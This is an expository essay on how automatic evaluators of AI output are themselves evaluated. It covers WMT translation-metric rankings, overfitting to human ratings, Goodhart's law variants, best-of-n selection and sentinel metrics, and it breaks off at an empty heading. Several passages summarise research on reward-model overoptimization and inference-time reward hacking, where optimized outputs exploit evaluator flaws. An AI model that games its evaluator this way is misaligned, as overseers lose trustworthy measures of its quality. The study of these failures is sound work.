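# When meta-evaluation metrics overfit to one validation target

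## How evaluators are themselves evaluated

Meta-evaluation measures how good an automatic evaluator is. An evaluator is anything that scores AI systems or their outputs without a person reading every item, such as a formula that compares a translation with a reference translation, or a language model that grades answers. Developers rely on evaluators because human readers are slow and expensive. Evaluators make mistakes, so developers check them, usually by comparing their scores with ones they trust more, most often human ratings. This comparison produces a number that developers use to choose, tune and advertise evaluators. Once people are working to raise that number, it can become a less reliable measure of how good an evaluator is.

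### The chain of measurement

For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot's answers are correct and useful to customers. This is the intended target, but the company cannot observe it across thousands of conversations a day. So it pays three annotators to grade 500 logged answers as wrong, partly right or right. Their grades are the validation target, the reference against which the company will check its evaluator. The evaluator is a judge, a language model that the company prompts to assign the same three grades.

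In the chain from AI system to evaluator to validation target to intended target, the company measures only the link between evaluator and validation target, which is how well the judge's grades match the annotators'. It assumes, without testing, that the annotators' grades reflect what customers need. It also assumes that the judge will grade next year's answers as well as it graded those 500, although by then the engineers may have trained the chatbot to score well with that judge.

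*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judges with three expert annotators. All of them graded the same 1,994 answers, each against a known correct answer. Four language models had written the answers, and one of them, Mixtral 8x22B, also ranked near the top as a judge, well ahead of the newer GPT-5 chat model. Mixtral may be good at judging, or it may just suit these particular answers, some of which it wrote. Agreement with this one set of grades can't show which explanation is right.

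Four common kinds of evaluator are metrics, judges, reward models and benchmarks. Metrics, which are older than judges, are formulas or small trained models that score a text, often by comparing it with one a person wrote. Researchers check them against human ratings of quality. They usually check judges against human labels too, either grades for single answers or choices between two. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then use it to select outputs or to train another model. They usually check it on preference pairs they kept out of its training, counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It scores whole systems, so it has to be checked against a reference that also concerns whole systems, such as a leaderboard built from users' votes or the outcome of a training run that developers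 hoped to predict.

### What the human raters do

"Human ratings" covers several different activities. In direct assessment, a rater reads a translation or an answer and gives it one number for overall quality, typically from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the rater instead marks each error in the text with a category and a severity, and a formula calculates the score. One such formula, from *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), adds 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a translation too garbled to mark up, so a lower total is better.

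The choice of human evaluation method can change which translation ranks higher. Suppose one translation's only error is a wrong date, and another's only flaws are four clumsy phrases. MQM deducts 5 points for the wrong date and 4 in total for the clumsy phrases, so the clumsy translation ranks higher. A rater doing direct assessment might well prefer the one with the wrong date.

Error span annotation (ESA) combines the two methods. The rater marks the errors and then sets a slider between 0 and 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) lists the slider's labels as broken, flawed, good and perfect. A newer variant, contrastive ESA, shows the rater the outputs of three systems at once.

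In pairwise preference, the rater picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale. Most reward models learn from this kind of data. A preference is quick to give, but it doesn't show how much better the winner was or whether both answers were bad.

### Turning agreement into a number

A meta-metric is a formula that reduces the comparison between an evaluator and a reference to one number. Suppose the annotators and the judge each grade the same five chatbot answers, giving 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for right.

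| Answer | Annotators | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

The simplest meta-metric is percent agreement, here three out of five, or 60%. Some of that would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the annotators and the judge each assigned grades at random, at their own rates. The annotators gave a 1 to 40% of answers and the judge gave a 1 to 20%, so the probability of a chance match on that grade is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The same calculation gives 0.16 for the middle grade and 0.08 for the lowest. P_e is therefore 0.32, and κ is 0.28 / 0.68, or about 0.41.

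Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For this table that is 0.55 / √(0.70 × 0.70), or about 0.79. The same judge on the same five answers gets a middling kappa of 0.41 and a strong correlation of 0.79, and both figures are correct. They differ because the judge grades B and D too low, which kappa counts in full and correlation largely ignores. If the company only wants to know which of two chatbots is better, and the judge is equally harsh on both, the harshness doesn't affect the comparison. If it wants to block every answer with a grade of 0, it will block D, which the annotators thought was partly right.

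The gap also appears in larger tables. Of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average grade. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual annotators about as well as, or better than, the annotators agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.80).

Kendall correlation and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Pairwise accuracy is the share of item pairs that the evaluator orders the same way as the reference. Kendall's τ is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by all pairs, so without ties it equals twice the accuracy minus one. When there are ties, accuracy depends on how they are counted. In the table, the annotators separate eight of the ten pairs, and the judge orders six of these the same way, reverses none and ties two. Its accuracy is 75%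 if the ties count as errors and 100% if they are left out.

All of these comparisons can be made at two levels. An item-level comparison looks at single answers. A system-level comparison averages each chatbot's scores and then checks whether the evaluator ranks the chatbots as people do. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so an evaluator that is unreliable on single answers can still rank systems well. Averaging doesn't remove biases, though. If an evaluator gives extra points for length, it will consistently overrate the wordier chatbot, and averaging over ten thousand answers will only make the wrong result look more certain.

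### The WMT competition

Machine translation has a long public record of testing its metrics. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has run a competition for metrics since 2008, using translations from its competition for translation systems. Teams in that competition translate documents they have not seen before, and the organisers add output from online services and general language models. The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with around 20 systems each. Human raters score the translations. Meanwhile, metric developers receive the same source texts and translations, with reference translations for some language pairs, and submit a score for every segment, which is now a passage of several sentences.

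Developers submit their entries before they can see the human ratings. The WMT (2026) task page set the deadline at 2 August and expected the ratings around September. Until then, entrants could see only how well their entries matched some automatic stand-in scores, with a warning that these do not reflect the true outcome.

When the ratings arrive, the organisers rank the metrics by agreement with them. For whole systems they have recently used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the statistical confidence of both the human and the metric comparisons. For each pair of translation systems, it computes one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores, and gives the metric 1 − |p_human − p_metric|. If the human scores don't separate the two systems (p = 0.5) and the metric's scores strongly favour one of them (p = 0.01), the metric gets 0.51 for that pair. It would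 also get 0.51 if its scores favoured the other system just as strongly (p = 0.99). Plain pairwise accuracy would give it either 1 or 0, largely by chance.

Freitag and colleagues count 201 configurations of the comparison in the 2022 round, 10 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. They write that none of the many possible approaches is necessarily right or wrong. Each approach measures a different property of the metric.

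The results also vary widely. In 2025 the language model GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge with no special training, was in the top group for ranking systems, with an average agreement of 0.849, but in the eighteenth group for single segments, at 0.489. The metric chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference, scored 0.789 on systems but was in the second group on segments. Because chrF is a fixed formula, changes in its rank from year to year reflect changes in the competition. In 2024 it came 20th of 26 metrics. In 2025 it was in the second group overall, well ahead of the new version of MetricX, a trained metric from Google whose previous version had shared first place the year before. The organisers had kept the same meta-metrics, but the languages, the difficulty and length of the texts, the translation systems and, for most language pairs, the rating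 method had changed. Lavie and colleagues point to several of these changes as possible causes and say that the result needs more analysis. This evidence suggests that agreement depends on both the evaluator and the validation target, so a new target can change the ranking.

A ranking table also doesn't show how the validation data was selected. In 2025 the WMT organisers used automatic metrics to choose which translation systems went into the test data, so metric scores helped to shape the data later used to rank the metrics. They also had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most. This was a sensible use of the rating budget, but it made the sample unlike everyday translation. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every submitted system apart from broken outliers.

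### How agreement becomes the thing to optimize

After each round, WMT releases the ratings, and developers use them to build the next round's metrics. The 2026 task page lists relative rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2022, MQM annotations from 2020 to 2024 and ESA scores from 2025. It offers these data "to help you train and tune your system".

Developers use WMT's human ratings to build their metrics. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned a language model on public WMT data to predict both MQM and ESA scores. Each training example carries a tag for the rating method behind its score, direct assessment or MQM. The tags are good engineering, and they also show that the model learns to predict the score a given rating method would produce. MetaMetrics-MT, in the top group in 2024, went further by directly optimizing agreement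 with the validation target. It is a weighted blend of existing metrics, and its developers chose the weights to maximize Kendall correlation with WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2022.

Choosing prompts and models by their results on past ratings creates the same pressure to overfit as training does. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a judge built for the 2026 round by testing prompts and commercial models on past ratings for two language pairs and keeping those that most reliably separated good translations from bad ones. About 30% of the ratings were held back for testing. This protects against choosing a setup that did well by luck, but the held-back ratings come from the same raters and instructions as the rest, while the 2026 round introduced new languages and contrastive ESA. Garland and Berger admit to "the cardinal sin of extrapolating". To reduce the risk when spotting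 error-free translations, they passed over the settings with the highest agreement on old data and looked for ones where agreement stayed level as the cut-off score changed.

Blind submission and fresh texts every year stop entrants from memorizing the answers, but an evaluator can still fit quirks of the annotation that persist between rounds. For two of the three language pairs in 2024, Freitag and colleagues used exactly the MQM set-up of the previous three rounds, so a metric that had learned its quirks would have kept winning.

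A metric that does well in meta-evaluation is then used for other purposes. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested a judge called TransRubric on the 2026 ratings and reported an average agreement of 0.832, against 0.830 for the best official entry, which runs on the same language model. The team then used TransRubric as the main measure of its own translation models, with two different language models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, as judges. It tested that pair separately on 651 comparisons between translations. The pair matched an expert-revised verdict 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for ten human annotators. Still, in the team's main results, DeepSeek's translation system ranks first by TransRubric but fourth among the same systems by another judge, GEMBA. A bias of the DeepSeek judge towards DeepSeek's translations would produce that pattern, and so would errors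 by GEMBA.

Translation developers also build metrics into their systems, as part of the training signal or to pick the best of several candidate translations. Lavie and colleagues warn them against judging a system by any metric used in training it.

The customer-service company faces the same hazards on a smaller scale. Chance overfitting happens when it tries forty prompts on its 500 graded answers and keeps one that scored best by luck. Another 500 grades from the same annotators would reveal this. Target overfitting happens when the judge reflects a quirk of those annotators or their instructions, such as a preference for long answers. Another 500 grades from the same people would not reveal this, because they would have the same quirk. Failure under optimization happens when the judge is accurate on ordinary answers but inaccurate on those a chatbot produces after engineers have selected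 or trained it for high scores.

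## Why a single validation target can mislead

A few lines of arithmetic can reproduce each of these failures. The models below are simple and assume normally distributed scores and additive errors. Real evaluators are more complicated, but the calculations show how large each failure can get and which new data would reveal it.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer has human scores for n AI systems and tries K evaluators on them, none of which has anything to do with quality. Each will still have some correlation r with the human scores, by luck. If an evaluator's scores are normally distributed, the quantity

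T = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, a standard reference curve for small samples. The developer keeps the evaluator with the highest r. This best value stays below a given level only if all K values do, which has probability F^K, where F is the probability for one evaluator. The median best value is therefore the one at which F = 0.5^(1/K).

If a developer tries K = 12 useless evaluators, F is 0.944, so the developer should expect the best one to reach a correlation that a single useless evaluator would exceed only 5.6% of the time. With nine systems, and so seven degrees of freedom, T is 1.82 and r = T / √(T² + n − 2) = 0.57. For K = 144, F is 0.995, T is 3.53 and r is 0.80, so half of all developers who try 144 useless evaluators on nine systems will find one that correlates with human judgement at 0.80 or better.

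| Median best correlation | 9 systems | 20 systems | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 unrelated evaluators | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 144 unrelated evaluators | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

System-level comparisons are the most vulnerable to luck because they have few data points. WMT has around 20 systems per language pair, and someone checking a benchmark against a leaderboard may have fewer. Luck matters much less for the customer-service company, which has forty prompts and 500 graded answers. If all forty prompts were useless, the best correlation among them would typically be about 0.09.

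The calculation assumes that the candidates are unrelated, and in practice they rarely are. If the 144 evaluators are 12 prompts in 12 almost identical wordings each, they amount to about 12 tries, and the median best value drops from 0.80 to 0.57. Judges built on different language models overlap too. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight judges and found that adding more of them did not necessarily add independent measurements.

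In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues studied this effect in image recognition, where researchers had reused the same test images for almost a decade. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on an average of 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. This similarity helps explain why newly collected test images revealed little or no overfitting. But the result offers little reassurance to a developer with nine systems, because ImageNet has 50,000 validation images.

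The error from luck also depends on whether the developer fixes the candidates in advance. For k fixed candidates and n test items, Mania and colleagues give this error as roughly √(log k / n). When the developer uses earlier scores to design later candidates, it can reach √(k/n) in the worst case. With 40 candidate prompts and 500 test answers, the two values are about 0.09 and 0.28. In practice, reuse seems to cause far less error than the worst case, partly because the candidates are similar to one another.

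If the candidates are instead all useful and equally good, picking the top scorer does no harm in itself, but its score is too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists about this "winner's curse", which arises when they choose a prompt and report its agreement on the same labelled texts. Leaderboards have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a company that tests 20 different private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, and publishes only the best. The expected score rose by 50 points, enough to turn an even match into one the model wins 57% of the time. Part of that gain is luck, though part could be real because the versions differed.

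Selection can also make the chosen model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned the settings of a simple classifier on artificial data, for which they could calculate the true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 points each and, on each sample, adjusted the settings step by step to lower the cross-validation error, which comes from repeatedly training on part of the sample and testing on the rest. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the average true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then rose, as the tuning began to fit peculiarities of the sample.

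They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. One had a single parameter controlling how it measured the similarity of two examples, and the other had a separate parameter for each input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet on eight of the 13 data sets, it had a better selection score but a higher average test error. On a heart disease data set with 13 features and 170 training examples, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version. The blended translation metric MetaMetrics-MT is similarly flexible because it has a tuned weight for each component.

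Cawley and Talbot trace the problem to the variance of the selection score, meaning how much it changes from one sample to another. A bias that raises every candidate's score equally is less harmful, because the best candidate still ranks first. More data reduces the variance. When Cawley and Talbot enlarged their validation sets from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones. However, more data does not remove a bias that favours some candidates over others.

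### A target with a bias of its own

Let t be the true quality of an answer, with variance 1. The annotators' rating is v = t + b, where b is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a taste for a certain length or tone, with variance 0.5. The company is choosing between two evaluators. Evaluator A's score is t plus random noise, and evaluator B's score is t + b plus random noise. The noise has variance 0.25 in both cases and is independent of everything else.

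B and the ratings v share both t and b, so their covariance is 1.5. B has variance 1.75 and v has variance 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5 / √(1.75 × 1.5), or 0.93. A shares only t with the ratings, so its correlation with them is 1 / √(1.25 × 1.5), or 0.73. The correlations with quality itself are 1 / √1.25 = 0.89 for A and 1 / √1.75 = 0.76 for B.

| | Correlation with ratings v | Correlation with quality t |
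|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Evaluator B | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The company will choose B, which is the worse measure of quality. B could have five times as much noise as A and still score higher in validation, 0.74 against 0.73, even though its correlation with quality would fall to 0.60. Even a perfect evaluator, one that reported t with no noise, would score below the original B, because its agreement with the ratings could not exceed 0.82.

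These are the correlations the company would find with unlimited data, so they are not due to chance. Hiring more annotators won't help if they all follow the instructions that caused the bias.

With equal noise, any amount of shared bias puts B first. How often real evaluators are in B's position is an empirical question and can't be derived from the model. The model does show that an evaluator can lead in validation, even by a large and statistically significant margin, and still do worse on what the company cares about.

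### Selecting outputs with the chosen evaluator

Having chosen B, the company uses it to pick answers. The chatbot writes several answers to each question, and the customer sees the one B scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. In this model, each component of B contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance:

- quality t: 1 / 1.75 = 57%
- rater bias b: 0.5 / 1.75 = 29%
- noise: 0.25 / 1.75 = 14%

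The best of 16 answers has an average B score 2.34 above the ordinary level. Of that gain, 1.34 is quality, 0.67 is bias and 0.33 is noise. For the best of 100, the score gain is 3.32 and the quality gain is 1.90. Quality keeps improving as the number of answers grows, but the gap between the score gain and the quality gain widens.

The company would also overestimate how much of the gain is real. In its validation data, ratings rise by 1.5 / 1.75, or 86%, of any rise in B's score. Quality rises by only 57% of the rise in B's score, so a forecast based on the ratings would be 50% larger than the improvement customers get.

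In the same model, an evaluator's correlation with quality is also the fraction of the possible gain it captures. Selecting with B yields 76% of the improvement that selecting on quality itself would. The relevant correlation is the one among answers to the same prompt, because the evaluator chooses between those. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help the judge choose among answers to the same prompt. The judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons and captured only 21% of the possible gain over random choice.

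### What it takes for quality to fall

None of this makes answers worse than they were without selection. In a linear Gaussian model, where everything is normally distributed and effects add up, average quality is a straight-line function of the score. The line slopes upward whenever the evaluator correlates positively with quality, so average quality keeps rising as the company selects harder.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that this holds even when the error is correlated with the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error does. In this case, which they call "benign", the goal keeps rising while the correlation between score and goal among the selected outputs fades towards zero. For B, the correlation with quality is 0.76 over all answers, 0.43 among the top tenth by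 score and 0.34 among the top hundredth. An engineer who rechecked B only on selected answers might conclude that it had stopped working, even though selecting by B was still improving quality. Some further assumption is needed for the goal itself to decline.

One possibility is that the bias does harm. Suppose b reflects length, and customers suffer when an answer is far too long or far too short, so that its value to them is t − b². Squaring matters here, because a harm in plain proportion to b would either slow the gain or reverse it from the start. On ordinary answers B still correlates with this value at 0.62, which looks respectable. But the average value of answers with score x is

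0.571x − 0.082x² − 0.357

which rises until x reaches 3.5, roughly the score of the best of 150 answers, and falls after that.

The error may also have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high score then most likely belongs to an ordinary answer with a huge error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if such an error is independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to its level before selection. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit. They examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring, but they also think that real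 errors are probably not independent of quality.

The harm that optimizing a score can do depends on whether the score's error is independent of the true goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Raising the score then drives the goal to its minimum, well below its level without selection.

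Normal distributions can produce a decline too, if right and wrong answers have different ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives correct answers a higher average score (μ_c against μ_w) but gives wrong answers more variable scores (σ_w above σ_c). In small samples the higher average decides which answer comes top. In large ones the wider spread does, because a few wrong answers get extremely high scores. The two sides draw level at about

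n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² )

With a lead of one point and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula gives only a rough crossover point, not the best sample size, but it shows that n* depends strongly on the spread of scores among wrong answers, which an average agreement figure doesn't measure.

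The remaining possibility is that optimization produces outputs unlike any the evaluator has been checked on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, think this mostly explains why quality rose and then fell in their experiments. They had proved the straight-line result for independent normal noise, so such noise alone could not explain the decline. They give the example of a reward model trained on answers where longer was always better, which would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping.

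In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways quality can change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Agreement on ordinary outputs does not determine which of these patterns will occur with a given evaluator.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

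These results are versions of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms that the usual wording conflates.

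**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. The 43% of B's gain that goes into bias and noise is an example. Chance overfitting is the same effect in the choice of evaluators, since the developer selects them by their measured agreement, which is their true agreement plus luck. The effect is unavoidable but fairly mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest form to beat, since one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount high scores. The company could do that by multiplying B's gains by 0.57, but it would need some measurement of t to find that number, because its own ratings would give 0.86. Heavy-tailed independent errors also belong here, although they do more damage than the normal noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model.

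In the **extremal** variant, extreme scores can occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. The evaluator may have learned a simplification that was good enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship may change beyond some point. The length example from Gao and colleagues fits this variant, as does the b² penalty, which is negligible for small b and dominant for large b. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

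A causal failure happens when someone changes one thing to improve another that is correlated with it but not caused by it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but instructing a chatbot to write more doesn't make its answers more informative. This failure requires an intervention that changes how answers are produced, such as editing a prompt or training a model, so it doesn't occur when someone only picks among existing answers.

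In the **adversarial** case, someone with their own goals responds to the measure. A company that privately tests 20 models and publishes only the luckiest knows that the public will choose by leaderboard score. Teams entering a metrics competition know the meta-metric in advance and can build towards it without being dishonest. The optimized model could in principle be the adversary too, but Gao and colleagues thought theirs was too weak for that.

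Target overfitting doesn't fit neatly under any one variant of Goodhart's law. In the calculation above, B is ahead of A before anyone has optimized anything, and the ratings' correlation with quality is still 0.82. The Goodhart effect begins when developers choose evaluators by those ratings, and it is regressional at first. The other variants also apply if developers go on to train evaluators on the ratings, or learn what the annotators like and design for it.

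### What a fresh holdout can detect

A holdout, which is validation data that the developer doesn't use for choosing, is a good check against high scores that arise by chance. The useless evaluator that scored 0.80 on nine systems has an expected correlation of zero on nine new ones. But with only nine systems the check is noisy, and one useless evaluator in eighteen will still exceed 0.57. The holdout also becomes less reliable if the developer reuses it after every change, although statisticians have designed holdouts that tolerate more reuse.

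B would score 0.93 again on a holdout from the same annotators, so detecting target overfitting requires data from annotators with a different bias. If a second group rates the answers with an equally large but independent bias, A stays at 0.73 and B drops to 0.62, which reverses the ranking. A second group trained on the same guidelines might share much of the first group's bias, and then B would keep most of its lead.

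An ordinary holdout also can't reveal failure under optimization, because it doesn't contain the answers that optimization produces. The company has to collect grades for the answers that B selects, or that the chatbot writes after training against B. Whether the original annotators' grades would reveal the decline depends on its cause. The annotators would notice if the chatbot had found nonsense that B scores highly, but not if the harm came from their own bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their experiments, where a simulated rater defines quality, so any mismatch between ratings and what people really want can't be detected.

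In the b² example, suppose training against B raises its average score from 3.5 to 7 and the straight-line relationships still hold. The annotators' ratings would double, from 3 to 6 points above the ordinary level, but the value to customers would fall back to that of an answer with an average score. To detect this fall, the company would need grades on the new answers from people who don't share the annotators' taste for length, or a record of what happened to the customers.

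## Probe metrics placed in translation rankings

One way to test whether a validation procedure rewards the wrong thing is to enter an evaluator that cannot do the job and see where it ranks. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) did this with the WMT metrics competition in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, building what they call sentinel metrics. An ordinary metric compares a translation with its source text, a reference translation, or both. Each sentinel metric takes only one of these three texts as input.

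The source-only and reference-only sentinels score a translation without taking it as input. The translation-only sentinel takes only the translation as input, so it can detect clumsy grammar but can't assess whether the translation has the right meaning.

In other respects, the sentinels resemble the trained metrics that lead the competition. Perrella and colleagues started from XLM-RoBERTa large, a multilingual language model, and added a small network that outputs one number. They trained it on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022 to minimize the squared difference between its output and the human score. Training took one pass over direct assessments and one over MQM scores. They then added the sentinels to the 2023 ranking, which used new texts and new ratings.

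The 2023 segment-level ranking averages six results, two for each of three language pairs. The translation-only sentinel averaged 0.626 and came tenth. COMET, an established trained metric that organizers enter as a baseline, averaged 0.622. The winner, XCOMET-Ensemble, averaged 0.697. The 0.004 gap between the sentinel and COMET means little, but a metric that can't check meaning should not score as well as COMET.

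### Credit for knowing which sentences are hard

One of the two results for each language pair was a Pearson correlation over all segments pooled. Perrella and colleagues recalculated it by grouping the translations by source text, computing a correlation within each group, and averaging these correlations. This completely changed the metric ranking for Chinese to English. Metrics can share a rank if a significance test finds no difference between them.

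| Metric | All segments pooled | Grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1st) | 0.421 (2nd) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 (3rd) | 0.201 (11th) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4th) | 0.000 (14th, last) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7th) | 0.434 (1st) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9th) | 0.364 (4th) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21st) | 0.263 (8th) |

GEMBA-MQM uses a prompt to get an MQM-style assessment from GPT-4, with no training on human scores. It ranked below all three sentinels in the pooled comparison.

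A metric that uses only the source sentence can still predict a translation's score. For example, systems X and Y each translate an easy sentence and a hard one. The source-only metric gives high scores to easy sentences. A second metric compares the two translations of each sentence and gives the better one two more points, but its scores don't depend on how hard the sentence is.

| Translation | Human score | Source-only metric | Comparing metric |
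|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, system X | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Easy sentence, system Y | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Hard sentence, system X | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Hard sentence, system Y | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Over all four rows, the correlation with the human scores is 16 / √(20 × 16) = 0.89 for the source-only metric and 4 / √(20 × 4) = 0.45 for the comparing metric. Pooling therefore favours the metric that can't distinguish X from Y. Within each sentence, the source-only metric is constant and gets no credit, while the comparing metric has a perfect correlation of 1. (With only two translations per sentence, the correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined, so real differences are less stark.) Grouping by system instead would increase the bias towards the source-only metric, because each system translates both sentences and only difficulty varies within each group. In the real data, the source-only sentinel's correlation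 rose to 0.561 when Perrella and colleagues grouped by system.

The effect was weaker for the other two language pairs, where the source-only sentinel had pooled correlations of 0.47 (English to German) and 0.33 (Hebrew to English). But with grouping, it fell to last place in all three language pairs. Kendall correlations followed the same pattern as Pearson correlations.

Pooling gives metrics credit for differences between source texts, which is the same problem Landesberg found with a judge. The sentinels kept their advantage on a new year's data, so this isn't chance overfitting. It can happen even if the annotators scored every translation correctly.

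In WMT's early rounds, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so only those could be compared. Once annotators began to score each translation separately, organizers could compare any two translations, and in 2021 they chose to pool them all because they thought grouping by source gave only a partial view. That view has some merit, because a publisher deciding which of a thousand translated pages to send to a human reviser has to compare pages with different sources, and it helps to know which pages were hard to translate. Perrella and colleagues concede that grouping by source doesn't test this ability. Grouping also leaves each correlation with only as many data points as there are translation systems, often about a dozen.

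Grouping by source is a better guide than pooling for choosing between translations or between systems, though. It also helped explain why, in the 2023 round, a metric called prismSrc had a moderate correlation on segments but a negative one on systems. The metric's pooled correlation for English to German was 0.425, and grouping by source reduced this to 0.102.

### Whether the leading metrics rely on difficulty

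Perrella and colleagues also compared the metrics directly with the sentinels. For Chinese to English, XCOMET-Ensemble had a correlation of 0.750 with the source-only sentinel, higher than its 0.650 with the human ratings. The other three metrics that beat all the sentinels also correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel than with the human ratings. Some of this agreement is expected, because hard sentences get worse translations and any good metric will therefore agree to some extent with a predictor of difficulty.

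How much agreement to expect depends on the noise in the ratings. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, used two further rounds of human ratings for these translations, which had correlations of 0.57 and 0.61 with the original round. If the rounds have equally large and independent errors, about 59% of the variance in the ratings reflects quality as the annotators understand it. A metric that captured this quality perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.540 / √0.59 = 0.70 with the source-only sentinel. For a metric only as accurate as XCOMET-Ensemble, with errors unrelated to the source, the figure would be

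0.650 × 0.540 / 0.59 = 0.59

The observed 0.750 is higher than both, so XCOMET-Ensemble probably overrates or underrates all the translations of certain sentences, in the same direction as the sentinel. But the estimate is rough, and the gap would vanish if only 47% of the variance in the ratings reflected quality.

Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that the two metrics have similar architectures, the same training objective and largely the same training data, which probably raises the correlation. These similarities explain how the metrics could share errors, but the concern remains. The sentinel's only input is the source text, so any error it shares with XCOMET-Ensemble must be predictable from that text. Such an error doesn't affect the choice between translations of a sentence if it shifts all their scores equally. XCOMET-Ensemble also clearly uses the translation, because it could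 not otherwise have come second when translations were grouped by source.

Length is a more concrete sign of a shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a Chinese-to-English translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, even though annotators rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. GEMBA-MQM gave its top score to several translations of more than 1,200 characters. But long translations do contain more errors on average, and a model trained on squared error minimizes its expected error under uncertainty by predicting the average score for that length. Low scores for long texts could therefore come from this averaging as well as from a failure to process the texts properly.

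The sentinels prove that a metric can rank high in the pooled comparison without using the translation, but not that any other metric earned its rank that way. Testing this would require an intervention, such as adding or correcting an error in the translation of a hard sentence and checking whether the score changes as much as it should.

### Accuracy with ties

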